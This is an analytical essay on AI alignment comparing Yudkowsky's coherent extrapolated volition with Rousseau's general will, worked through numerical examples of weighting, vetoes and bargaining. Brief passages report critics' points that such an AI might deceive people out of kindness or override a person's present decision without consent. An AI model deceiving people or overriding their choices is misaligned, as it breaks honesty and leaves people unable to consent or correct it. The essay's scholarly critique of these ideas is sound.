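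Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent, so coherent extrapolated volition is not a simple majority vote. He gives no formula, so the weights in this example are invented. Out of 100 people, 60 vaguely want artificial moons to light the night, with a weight of 0.1 each. Ten clearly and strongly want dark skies, with a weight of 0.9 each, and the other 30 don't care. The moons get 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the dark skies get 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the AI doesn't build the moons.

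If the 60 had a weight of 0.2, their total would be 12 and they would outweigh the ten. The result therefore depends on how we measure one person's wishes against another's, which was also the difficulty with adding up payoffs. Yudkowsky says which things should affect the weights but not how to measure them. It isn't clear, for instance, whether a man who feels strongly about everything should count for more than a calmer neighbour on every question.

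Yudkowsky adds that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. One way would be to count every objection twice. Suppose 70 people support a change, each with a weight of 0.5, and 20 oppose it, each with a weight of 0.9. The supporters' total is 35 and the opponents' is 18, so a plain comparison favours the change. Doubling the objections raises the opponents' total to 36, which is enough to stop it.

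He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer people towards one. Ruling out one of 100 possible futures leaves people 99, while choosing one takes away the other 99. The AI should need more agreement to aim for a more specific future, and less to rule out a narrower range of futures.

Distance and spread should also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

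These rules make the AI cautious, but their effect depends on how one divides up the possible futures. Ending old age, for example, would require a lot of agreement under Yudkowsky's rule, even though it sounds like preventing a harm and he objects to ageing. People grow old in nearly every future we currently expect, so preventing it would rule out a very wide range of futures.

### When the wishes don't agree

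Yudkowsky expects people to agree more after extrapolation than before, because some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts and others on poor reasoning or on impulses people would rather not have. He also argues that hatred tends to cancel out. In his example, Belfast's Catholics and Protestants hate each other, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone. Gandhi's and King's wishes "add up instead of cancelling out", a contrast that recalls Rousseau's pluses and minuses.

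This makes some sense, because people usually oppose a wish to hurt them but not a wish to help them. But hatreds cancel only if they are mutual and about equally strong. If a large group hates a small one, most of the large group's hatred may be left over.

The AI isn't supposed to create agreement where there is none. If humanity's future depends on decisions people have yet to make, it should leave the options open and wait. If spread and muddle make the whole system too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess at an answer. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense.

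Yudkowsky would let the programmers try more than one definition of what humanity wants, within limits. For example, the system might vary how far it extrapolates and run the steps in two different orders. It should stop at the first satisfactory result instead of searching for the most coherent one, and a person should check that the answer makes sense. Without such limits, the programmers could keep changing the definition until it produced an agreement they liked.

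The AI may not need to know what each individual would want. Yudkowsky suggests that it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to a proposition, without knowing which ones. If each person independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, a group of about 2,700 would be large enough to give a 99 per cent chance that the share who agree falls in that range.

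Large numbers don't correct an error that goes in the same direction for everyone, as with the orator who misled the whole assembly. Yudkowsky worries that the AI might have to use rough models of people, and that these might all be wrong in the same direction. It might need rough models because a perfectly detailed simulation of a person could itself be a person.

### A change of mind and an 80 per cent bloc

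Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules before the paper was finished. Two days after first writing it, he decided that he had confused two purposes for CEV. One was a *Nice Place to Live*, a lasting arrangement in which the AI acts on humanity's combined volition. The other, which he now wanted, was an *initial dynamic*, a starting process that works out what arrangement humanity would want and then, if necessary, replaces itself.

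A rule that protects minorities by requiring broad compromise for any change can be a problem in a starting process, because removing the rule also takes broad compromise. The programmers' first attempt might then last forever. Yudkowsky therefore thought a sufficiently strong win might need to be enough to rewrite the entire process. He moved the rules about coherence and influence to the "auxiliary dynamics" of a Nice Place to Live, and said they should appear in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make that dynamic too hard to change.

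This leaves unclear how the starting process combines wishes. The example of 60 and 10 per cent belongs to the rules he had just moved. Elsewhere in the paper he writes of "a majority vote of extrapolated volitions", though he had said coherence was not simply a majority vote.

The change matters most in another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which only 20 per cent of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent from the process, or make sure they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

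Under the earlier rules, the 20 per cent would have had a better chance. If each of the 80 has a weight of 0.3 and each of the 20 a weight of 0.9, the totals are 24 and 18, so the majority wins a simple comparison. Counting objections twice raises the minority's total to 36, enough to block the rule. A starting process that gives objections no extra weight removes this protection.

Yudkowsky considers adding a bill of rights but decides against it. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that by imposing them he would be taking over the world. He would allow a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition would add a bill of rights of its own, but nothing in the process guarantees this.

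He also rejects giving each person their own extrapolated wish. A collective process could later let individuals go their own way, but if the programmers started with separate individuals, no collective decision could correct the rules for how they affect one another.

### Later versions

In a 2008 statement quoted in the discussion site LessWrong's entry on CEV, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition must be coherent. If an extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing. He was describing an AI that extrapolates a single human, so the restriction applies within one person's wishes as well as between people.

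His longer account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a simple case in which almost everybody wants not to be turned into paperclips, but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If it finds no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition.

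Sometimes, though, the AI has to choose. If you can bring two people only one kind of juice, Arbital recommends one that they both like. If there isn't one, it recommends finding a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flipping a coin to decide who gets their way. The coin flip settles the disagreement fairly without finding something they agree on.

Arbital also suggests a *parliamentary model*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each party in the imagined parliament has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions it cares about most. In a simplified version, each of 100 people gets ten points to divide among all questions. If five vegans each put all ten points toward protecting animals and the other 95 people each put half a point against it, the vegans win by 50 to 47.5. The man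 who feels strongly about everything loses his advantage, since he also has only ten points.

Members of a parliament also bargain, and what they can demand depends on what happens if they don't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if they fail to agree. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection that this gives far too much power to anyone who wants others to suffer. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, worth −100 to each victim, while any other dictator would create a heaven worth +1. The random choice is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. He would rather have an empty future, worth 0, so the 1 per cent can demand nearly all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone.

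Arbital returns to the problem of a selfish majority, now 90 per cent of people, who would gain so much from their power that they could outbid the minority even in a parliament. It proposes a series of checks. The AI works out the CEV of everyone and then that of the people who contributed to the project, which can only accept or reject the first result. If the contributors' CEV rejects that result, the AI tries again after removing the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that involve using unchecked power without caring about others. If the contributors' CEV rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down.

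These checks would protect the minority in the example, because the contributors are assumed to belong to it. If the contributors were the selfish ones, they could reject a decent result but could not replace it with their own. Either way, their extrapolated wishes count for more than other people's. In 2004 Yudkowsky had written that programmers didn't deserve a larger vote than anybody else, though he had always let them refuse to go ahead.

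Arbital counts all living people equally, partly because this is an obvious place to agree to draw the line. A commenter on the page disputes this, since others could just as well argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, giving them a reason to fight the plan.

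Plentiful resources might make some of these conflicts less serious. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that people needn't agree about everything, since they already live with different preferences without conflict, and that a practical analysis has to consider the physical resources an AI controls. The commenter would reply that this helps people who only want happy, normal lives, but not those who care about what happens in the world as a whole, because nobody can satisfy two incompatible wishes about the same world.

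### Does extrapolation bring people together?

In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong argues that extrapolation could make agreement harder. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave much alike in daily life, but if each could redesign the universe, one person's ideal world would often be hell for another. Armstrong would therefore combine people's volitions before extrapolating them.

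In the diamond example, if Fred asks for box A and his wife asks for box B because they disagree about where the diamond is, combining their wishes first produces a conflict. Extrapolating first shows that they both want box B. Armstrong's order (combining first) works better for disagreements that grow as people follow their ideals further, and Yudkowsky's (extrapolating first) works better for disagreements that rest on mistakes. An AI would need to identify which kind of disagreement it faced before choosing an order. One reply to Armstrong suggests asking what people would want in concrete situations they had lived through, not what their ideologies imply about the universe.

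Other critics doubt that there is a shared coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for the AI to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and discover that they share one CEV. It finds the idea not very useful, since people actually have the morality of their own culture. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to treating disagreement as a mistake that hides something "true and deep". *Positive Alignment* (2026) regards CEV as a forerunner of its own approach but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

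These criticisms apply more to Yudkowsky's hopes than to his rules. He thought there was probably no single moral theory for everyone to discover, and his proposal has the AI do nothing where it finds no agreement. But if the critics are right, the AI would have little to do, and the proposal wouldn't settle the large questions on which people most need an answer.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". The AI would deceive people if it concluded that their idealised selves would approve of a kindly deception. The paper proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which no extrapolated wish could override. It defends these as means that almost any goal requires, which partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about programmers imposing their own values. But the floor would do little to protect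 the 20 per cent, because a selfish majority could exclude them honestly and by predictable rules.

### Attempts at a formal account

Most recent formal work combines the preferences or feedback people actually give, not their extrapolated wishes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that does this using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and includes proofs that some current methods break rules a fair method should satisfy. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the general lesson of Arrow's impossibility theorem is that a method based only on rankings must either give some people excessive power or let the choice between A and B depend partly on other options. The theorem doesn't apply directly to CEV, which also uses the strength of people's wishes, but CEV must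 then compare those strengths between people.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses another result, which John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If every person and the AI choose consistently between risks, and the AI prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the AI must in effect maximise a weighted sum of people's gains. Yudkowsky's first asymmetry doesn't fit this, because a sum treats a loss of 2 as the exact opposite of a gain of 2, whereas an AI that counted objections twice would give the loss more weight.

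| | First person | Second person | Total with objections doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | +3 | −2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Change B | −2 | +3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Both changes | +1 | +1 | +2 |

If the AI considers the changes separately, it rejects each one, although making the two changes together would leave both people better off. If it considers them together, it accepts them. Yudkowsky's rules don't specify how the AI should group questions, so the same wishes could lead to different results.

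*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises adding up preferences and argues that bargaining and social contracts are more workable where people's values conflict. Cederborg's example shows that bargaining also needs careful rules, especially about what happens if it fails. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) doubts that social choice can settle who should count, how to measure their views and how to combine them. CEV would leave some of these questions to people's extrapolated volitions, but it needs provisional answers to all of them before it can extrapolate or combine anything.

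### Where the proposal stands

Yudkowsky still treats CEV as an ideal, but not as something to try first. According to Arbital, the first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks, and CEV might be a goal people could agree on in advance for the second. Even then, it is meant only for builders who are extremely confident they can give an AI a complicated goal. The main problems listed in LessWrong's entry are that CEV is hard to implement and that human values may not converge.

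People still disagree about whether CEV respects consent. Liron Shapira debated this with Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* in October 2026. Elmore thinks Yudkowsky didn't properly take humanity's consent into account, while Shapira thinks CEV already includes it. The 2004 paper gives Shapira's view some support, because in its proposal the AI must replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions are against using it.

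But this is still a prediction about what people would say. Yudkowsky writes that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. But he lets the AI go against Fred's present decision if it predicts that Fred would later be horrified by the result. The AI would then be acting without Fred's consent, even though he may be glad of it afterwards.

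## Whether coherent extrapolated volition performs Rousseau's operation

Rousseau and Yudkowsky both deny that we can learn what a people wants by adding up what its members say they want. Rousseau tells the reader to take away the pluses and minuses that cancel, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have an AI act where people's wishes agree. How well CEV matches Rousseau's instruction depends on what we think he was cancelling.

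Writers who connect Rousseau with AI have mostly asked other questions. Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, suggests that an impartial AI could gather public opinion and find policies that everyone can accept. Kim quotes Rousseau's description of the will of all as a sum of private wills, but stops just before the sentence about the pluses and minuses. Kim also says that the general will belongs to a completely different realm from private wills. If so, it is hard to see how Rousseau could reach it by subtracting the pluses and minuses from "these same wills".

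Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, is more worried about AI, which may privatise public debate and weaken people's wills if a few large companies control it. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies Rousseau's distinction between the general will and the will of all to AI, and emphasises each person's continuing commitment rather than cancelling. Azuma (2014), in *General Will 2.0*, rereads Rousseau in light of today's information environment. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau as forerunners of AI alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. It adopts Rousseau's point that a sum of individual wills is not the general will.

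None of these works appears to compare Rousseau's cancelling with CEV, so the comparison below is a reconstruction that neither Rousseau's commentators nor Yudkowsky has defended.

### Whose wills, and how much they count

Rousseau starts from citizens' current wills and doesn't correct them before the cancelling begins, even though citizens may misjudge their own good. In CEV, the AI extrapolates people's wishes before combining them. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a related approach in which a machine learns people's values by observing their choices. That is closer to Rousseau's starting point, though people's choices also reflect their mistakes.

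Rousseau gives each citizen one vote. Yudkowsky also wants to include everyone, and he strongly dislikes giving wiser or kinder people more weight, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement". But his AI would give more weight to strong, clear wishes than to weak or muddled ones. Rousseau mentions no such weighting, although some readings of him need it, including the one that treats the pluses and minuses as numbers to be added.

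Weighing wishes by strength can favour people with unusual preferences, even if we try to put everyone on the same scale. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that rescales each person's preferences to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread, and then maximises the sum. Suppose there are 100 options. Bob gives one option a value of 1 and the rest 0, while each of five other people gives 1 to fifty options and 0 to the other fifty. After rescaling, Bob values his favourite about 10.05 more than any other option, while each of the others values a good option only 2 more than a bad one. If all five dislike Bob's favourite, he outweighs them by 10.05 to 10, although he would lose by five to one if each person had one vote.

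The two operations also treat blocs differently. For Rousseau, a dominant bloc leaves no general will, but in CEV a large bloc can count as strong agreement. Yudkowsky's AI works out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so some of them may agree because they have influenced one another. He would let the AI ignore some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, but shared influence doesn't in itself reduce coherence. On the jury reading of Rousseau, shared influence would make the agreement weaker evidence.

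### Ten citizens, a harbour and a road

Suppose all ten citizens of a town want a harbour. Each wants to be exempt from the harbour tax and opposes exempting the other nine. Six want a new road to run north and four want it to run south, but all ten prefer either road to none.

The harbour costs 10 and is worth 1.5 to each citizen, so if everyone pays 1, everyone gains 0.5. Each citizen values a road in his preferred direction at 3, a road in the other direction at 1 and no road at 0. For now, suppose that extrapolation doesn't change anybody's wishes.

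| | Harbour | Adrien's exemption | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net votes | Yes, 10–0 | No, 1–9 | North, 6–4 |
| Barry's blocked claims | Yes | No | A road, but no direction |
| Runciman and Sen | Yes, with enforced payment | Not ruled out, but would lose a vote | A fair procedure decides |
| Votes as judgements | Probably good | Probably bad | North probably better |
| CEV | Yes | No | A road, direction perhaps left open |

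The net-vote results assume that citizens vote on each question separately and don't form factions. If six citizens agree to exempt one another from paying, they win by 6–4, and each of the other four pays 2.5 for a harbour worth 1.5. Choosing the northern road also requires comparing the two roads directly. If only exactly opposite rankings cancel, none of the ten rankings cancel, because everybody ranks having no road last.

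On Barry's reading, the other nine can block Adrien's exemption, but blocking doesn't help with the road, because the four can't block the six and no direction treats both groups alike.

Surprisingly, Runciman and Sen's test allows Adrien to be exempt from the tax. If he pays nothing, the other nine pay about 1.11 each and still gain 0.39. With three exemptions, the other seven still gain about 0.07 each. Everyone is better off than with no harbour, and withdrawing an exemption would hurt the man who had it. A fourth exemption would leave the remaining taxpayers worse off than with no harbour. The test therefore doesn't require equal taxation, and the town needs a fair procedure to settle both the exemptions and the road.

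Treating the votes as judgements assumes that citizens are saying what they think is good for the town, not what suits them. If each is independently right 60 per cent of the time and the starting odds are even, the margin of two votes makes the odds 2.25 to 1 that the northern road is better. The odds are about 26 to 1 against Adrien's exemption and 58 to 1 in favour of the harbour.

The reading through infinitesimal calculus doesn't determine whether the road should go north or south. If we write 0 for south and 1 for north and line the citizens up in that order, the differences between neighbours add up to 1. They would also add up to 1 if nine citizens wanted north and one wanted south.

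Suppose CEV gives everyone's wishes equal weight and the AI counts objections twice, as in the earlier examples. Six citizens support north over south, but the four objections count as eight. Four support south over north, but the six objections count as twelve. Neither direction passes, though all ten citizens want a road.

The result changes if the AI compares the options differently. When it compares each road with no road, both pass by ten to nothing, so it still has to choose between them. If it takes a simple majority of extrapolated volitions, it chooses north. If the six care only slightly (a weight of 0.2 each) and the four care strongly (0.9 each), the totals are 1.2 for north and 3.6 for south. South then wins even if the northerners' objections count twice.

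Yudkowsky might not want the AI to choose this road at all. In his Nice Place to Live, the AI would set a few universal background rules instead of arranging every detail of people's lives. Rousseau similarly restricts the assembly to general laws. A law about how towns should plan roads would suit both better than a decision about this road.

### Offsetting wishes or setting the question aside

The harbour and the exemptions make the two operations look alike. Both keep what the citizens have in common and block claims that only one citizen supports. Neither decides everything by the largest total. With the given payoffs, the northern road totals 22 and the southern road 18, but if the four valued the southern road at 5 instead of 3, it would win by 26 to 22. Yudkowsky would count that stronger preference, but he would also ask whether the six objected too strongly.

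*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes coherent extrapolated volition as perhaps the most perfect expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal, which AI must help it discover. People who think Rousseau's assembly discovers a common interest attribute a similar hidden goal to a single state.

The two methods differ in the road example, where the vote is six to four. Offsetting subtracts the four votes from the six and acts on the remaining two, whereas discarding sets the whole question aside because there is too much opposition. At nine to one, both methods give an answer, and at five to five, neither does.

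If everyone has equal weight and objections count twice, a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the votes. Rousseau could accept such a rule for the more important decisions, but he thought a majority of one should be enough when a decision is urgent. Yudkowsky's AI would wait if people's wishes were too unsettled, so the town would have no road until somebody chose a direction.

A preference for "no" can also protect people. When six citizens try to exempt themselves at the expense of the other four, the four objections count double, as eight, and block them. Seven could still outvote three, by 7 to 6, if everyone has equal weight. If we measure gains and losses in money instead, the seven save 7 in total and the other three lose 7, so doubling the losses blocks the plan. In this case, CEV can come closer than a simple majority vote to what Rousseau wanted.

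Yudkowsky compares wishes that reinforce one another to the light in a laser, which suggests that opposing wishes offset each other rather than being discarded. Two equal waves in step make a wave twice as high, and two exactly out of step cancel. If wishes combined in this way, six for north and four for south would leave a remainder of two for north. Under Yudkowsky's rules, however, that remainder might not be enough for the AI to act.

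Finding nothing in common also means something different in each theory. Runciman and Sen note that Rousseau's general will can't change, although private wills may override it. In Rousseau's theory, if an assembly loses sight of the common interest, something has gone wrong with the citizens or the state. For Yudkowsky, finding nothing is one of the answers the AI might reach and doesn't show that anyone has failed. The two views are closer if we agree with Estlund that people may have no common interest to find.

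### The gains in a compromise

Discarding the question of the road could hurt everyone. If nobody may build a road until the citizens agree on its direction, each gets nothing, although even the losing side would have gained 1 from either road.

The citizens can do still better by bargaining than by tossing a coin, which gives each of them an expected gain of 2. If money is worth the same to everyone, they can build the northern road and have each of the six northerners pay 0.8 and each of the four southerners receive 1.2, so that all ten gain 2.2. Nobody wanted this combination of a road and a payment at the start. It came from their disagreement, and a search for wishes they already shared would not have found it.

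Dobrescu objects that readings of Rousseau based on cooperative gains treat the cancelling only as a metaphor for making the best collective choice. The objection is fair, but the bargain is still worthwhile even if nothing cancels.

The harbour itself might not get built if the AI considered each payment separately. Suppose the town builds it a section at a time, and every payment of 1 produces benefits of 1.5, shared equally by all ten citizens. Adrien loses 0.85 by paying, because he gets back only 0.15, while the other nine gain 1.35 in total. If the AI counts his loss twice, it becomes 1.7, and the AI doesn't make him pay. The same applies to everyone else, so the harbour isn't built, even though it would have left each citizen 0.5 better off. If the AI considers all ten payments together, nobody objects.

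Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that extrapolated people would want the AI to consider the payments together, since they would understand the problem at least as well as the citizens do. Yudkowsky writes, about rival AI projects, that "a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate on the Prisoner's Dilemma". If all ten extrapolated citizens want a workable bargain, then their wishes agree on the bargain.

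This reply works well for the two prisoners. If the second man keeps silent, the first man's confession takes one year off his own sentence and adds eight to his partner's. If the second man confesses, the first man's confession takes off four years and adds five. In both cases the partner's objection outweighs the first man's gain, even without being counted twice, so an AI that weighed their wishes would prevent both confessions. The preference for "no" helps to produce Runciman and Sen's cooperative solution.

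It works less well for the road, because better-informed people may still want different bargains. The six northerners would rather win a vote and gain 3 than pay compensation and gain 2.2. The four southerners would rather have the compensation, or a coin toss, than lose the vote and gain 1. All ten prefer any of these procedures to having no road, so the AI could find agreement on having some road and using some procedure, but still be unable to build anything because they disagree about which procedure to use. Arbital's suggestion of flipping a coin when two people can't agree on a juice would end the deadlock, but the AI would no longer be acting only where wishes agree.

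Yudkowsky would want compromise whenever people write rules in his Nice Place to Live, so the ten citizens could compromise about the road there. But they would have less protection while the starting process decided how they should compromise.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on standards for AI systems, suited to each system's role. An AI planning the town's road might then have to consult both groups and compensate those who lose out. This leaves more of the bargaining to the people affected, though they could still fail to agree.

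### The closest reading of Rousseau

Barry's reading gives nearly the same results as CEV in the town, though for different reasons. Barry's citizens have to be able to block a claim themselves. In CEV, a claim fails because the AI takes their extrapolated objections into account, even if the citizens are too weak or poorly informed to block it.

The cancelling that Barry describes appears more clearly in Yudkowsky's argument for choosing CEV. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky asks the rest of us what he should do about people like Dennis, but says he will delete each person's own name from the advice they give. I can't tell him to give the world to me, so my best remaining advice is not to give it to Dennis either. If everybody reasons this way, each person's claim to own the world drops out, leaving a rule that treats everyone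 alike.

Rousseau similarly says that a law may create privileges but may not give them to anybody by name. Adrien can't ask the assembly for a law exempting Adrien, and if he proposes to exempt everyone, there will be no harbour.

Yudkowsky's other example is even closer to the d'Argenson footnote. He imagines members of al-Qaeda building a powerful AI and asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Neither side would want the other to build in its own values. Yudkowsky thinks each would advise the other to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and should therefore take that advice itself. The two sides agree by opposition to each other's claim, much as Rousseau says all interests agree "by opposition to that of each".

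This argument is about whose wishes the AI should consult, and it doesn't settle what the AI should do with them. The al-Qaeda programmers might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes because they expected people who knew more to become Muslims, while the American expected such people to become atheists. The extrapolation could disappoint one side or both.

The jury reading also resembles CEV in treating a citizen's vote as a fallible judgement, so he may want the wrong law for the same reason that Fred wants the wrong box. But Rousseau's voters improve the result by pooling their judgements, whereas Yudkowsky's AI tries to correct each person's mistakes before combining their wishes. The AI could correct an error that all ten citizens shared, but pooling their votes would not.

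Runciman and Sen, who wanted to do without a second, truer set of preferences, are further from CEV. Their model, like Yudkowsky's, still requires people to share some aims. They say it applies only where there is some agreement about social goals, on matters ranging from litter laws to national economic policy.

### Extrapolation in place of cancellation

*The will of all*, from the University of Waterloo, attributes the difference between the will of all and the general will to people not knowing where their common interest lies. If that were the only cause, extrapolation could make the cancelling unnecessary, because an AI that knew what served the town could work out what each citizen would want if he knew it too.

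But Adrien's wish for an exemption doesn't depend on ignorance. He knows that the tax would cost him 1 and the harbour would be worth 1.5 to him. Learning more might help him argue for his exemption more persuasively. To remove the wish, the AI would have to use another part of the extrapolation and ask whether Adrien wishes he were less selfish. If he is content to be selfish, his extrapolated volition may still include the exemption.

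Rousseau also expected people to improve. Blunden (2026), in *Rousseau and Hegel on the Universal Will*, says that both philosophers saw moral education and a good state as the keys to freedom in a large community. Education changes Adrien himself, while extrapolation changes only the AI's model of him. He may pay a tax that a better Adrien would support, without having become any better.

The town doesn't need extrapolation to defeat the exemptions, because nine people already oppose each one. Extrapolation could be more useful for the road, where cancelling leaves only a small majority. Suppose four of the six northerners dislike the southern route because they wrongly believe it floods. Once the AI corrects their mistake, eight citizens want the southern route and two want the northern one. South then wins even if the two objections count twice. North won the original net vote, so extrapolation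 would reverse the result of cancelling rather than reach the same result by another method.

If the six just want a road near their homes, better information may not change what they want. The AI could ask whether they wish they were more generous, but the four southerners might wish the same about themselves. Each group might then offer the road to the other, and they would still have to choose where to build it.

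Dai criticizes much research on AI and ethics for treating ethical mistakes as failures of knowledge, as if more data could always bring an AI closer to the right action. For Dai, a political question involves competing human wills, each of which deserves respect. CEV allows for conflicts that remain after everyone knows more, but it then needs a rule for combining wishes, which is the role cancellation plays for Rousseau.

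The two theories also differ on what someone who loses should believe. Rousseau's outvoted citizen should conclude that he was mistaken about the general will. Yudkowsky says that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He might disagree with the result because he had missed something, because his own extrapolated volition differed from humanity's, or because the programmers had chosen a poor starting process. So a southerner could live with the northern road and still think it was the wrong choice.

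Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to become less important as people grow wiser. When their decisions match their extrapolated volitions closely enough, a direct vote could replace the AI's predictions. If six of the ten citizens still wanted the northern road and four the southern one, the group would have to decide for itself what to do about the minority.
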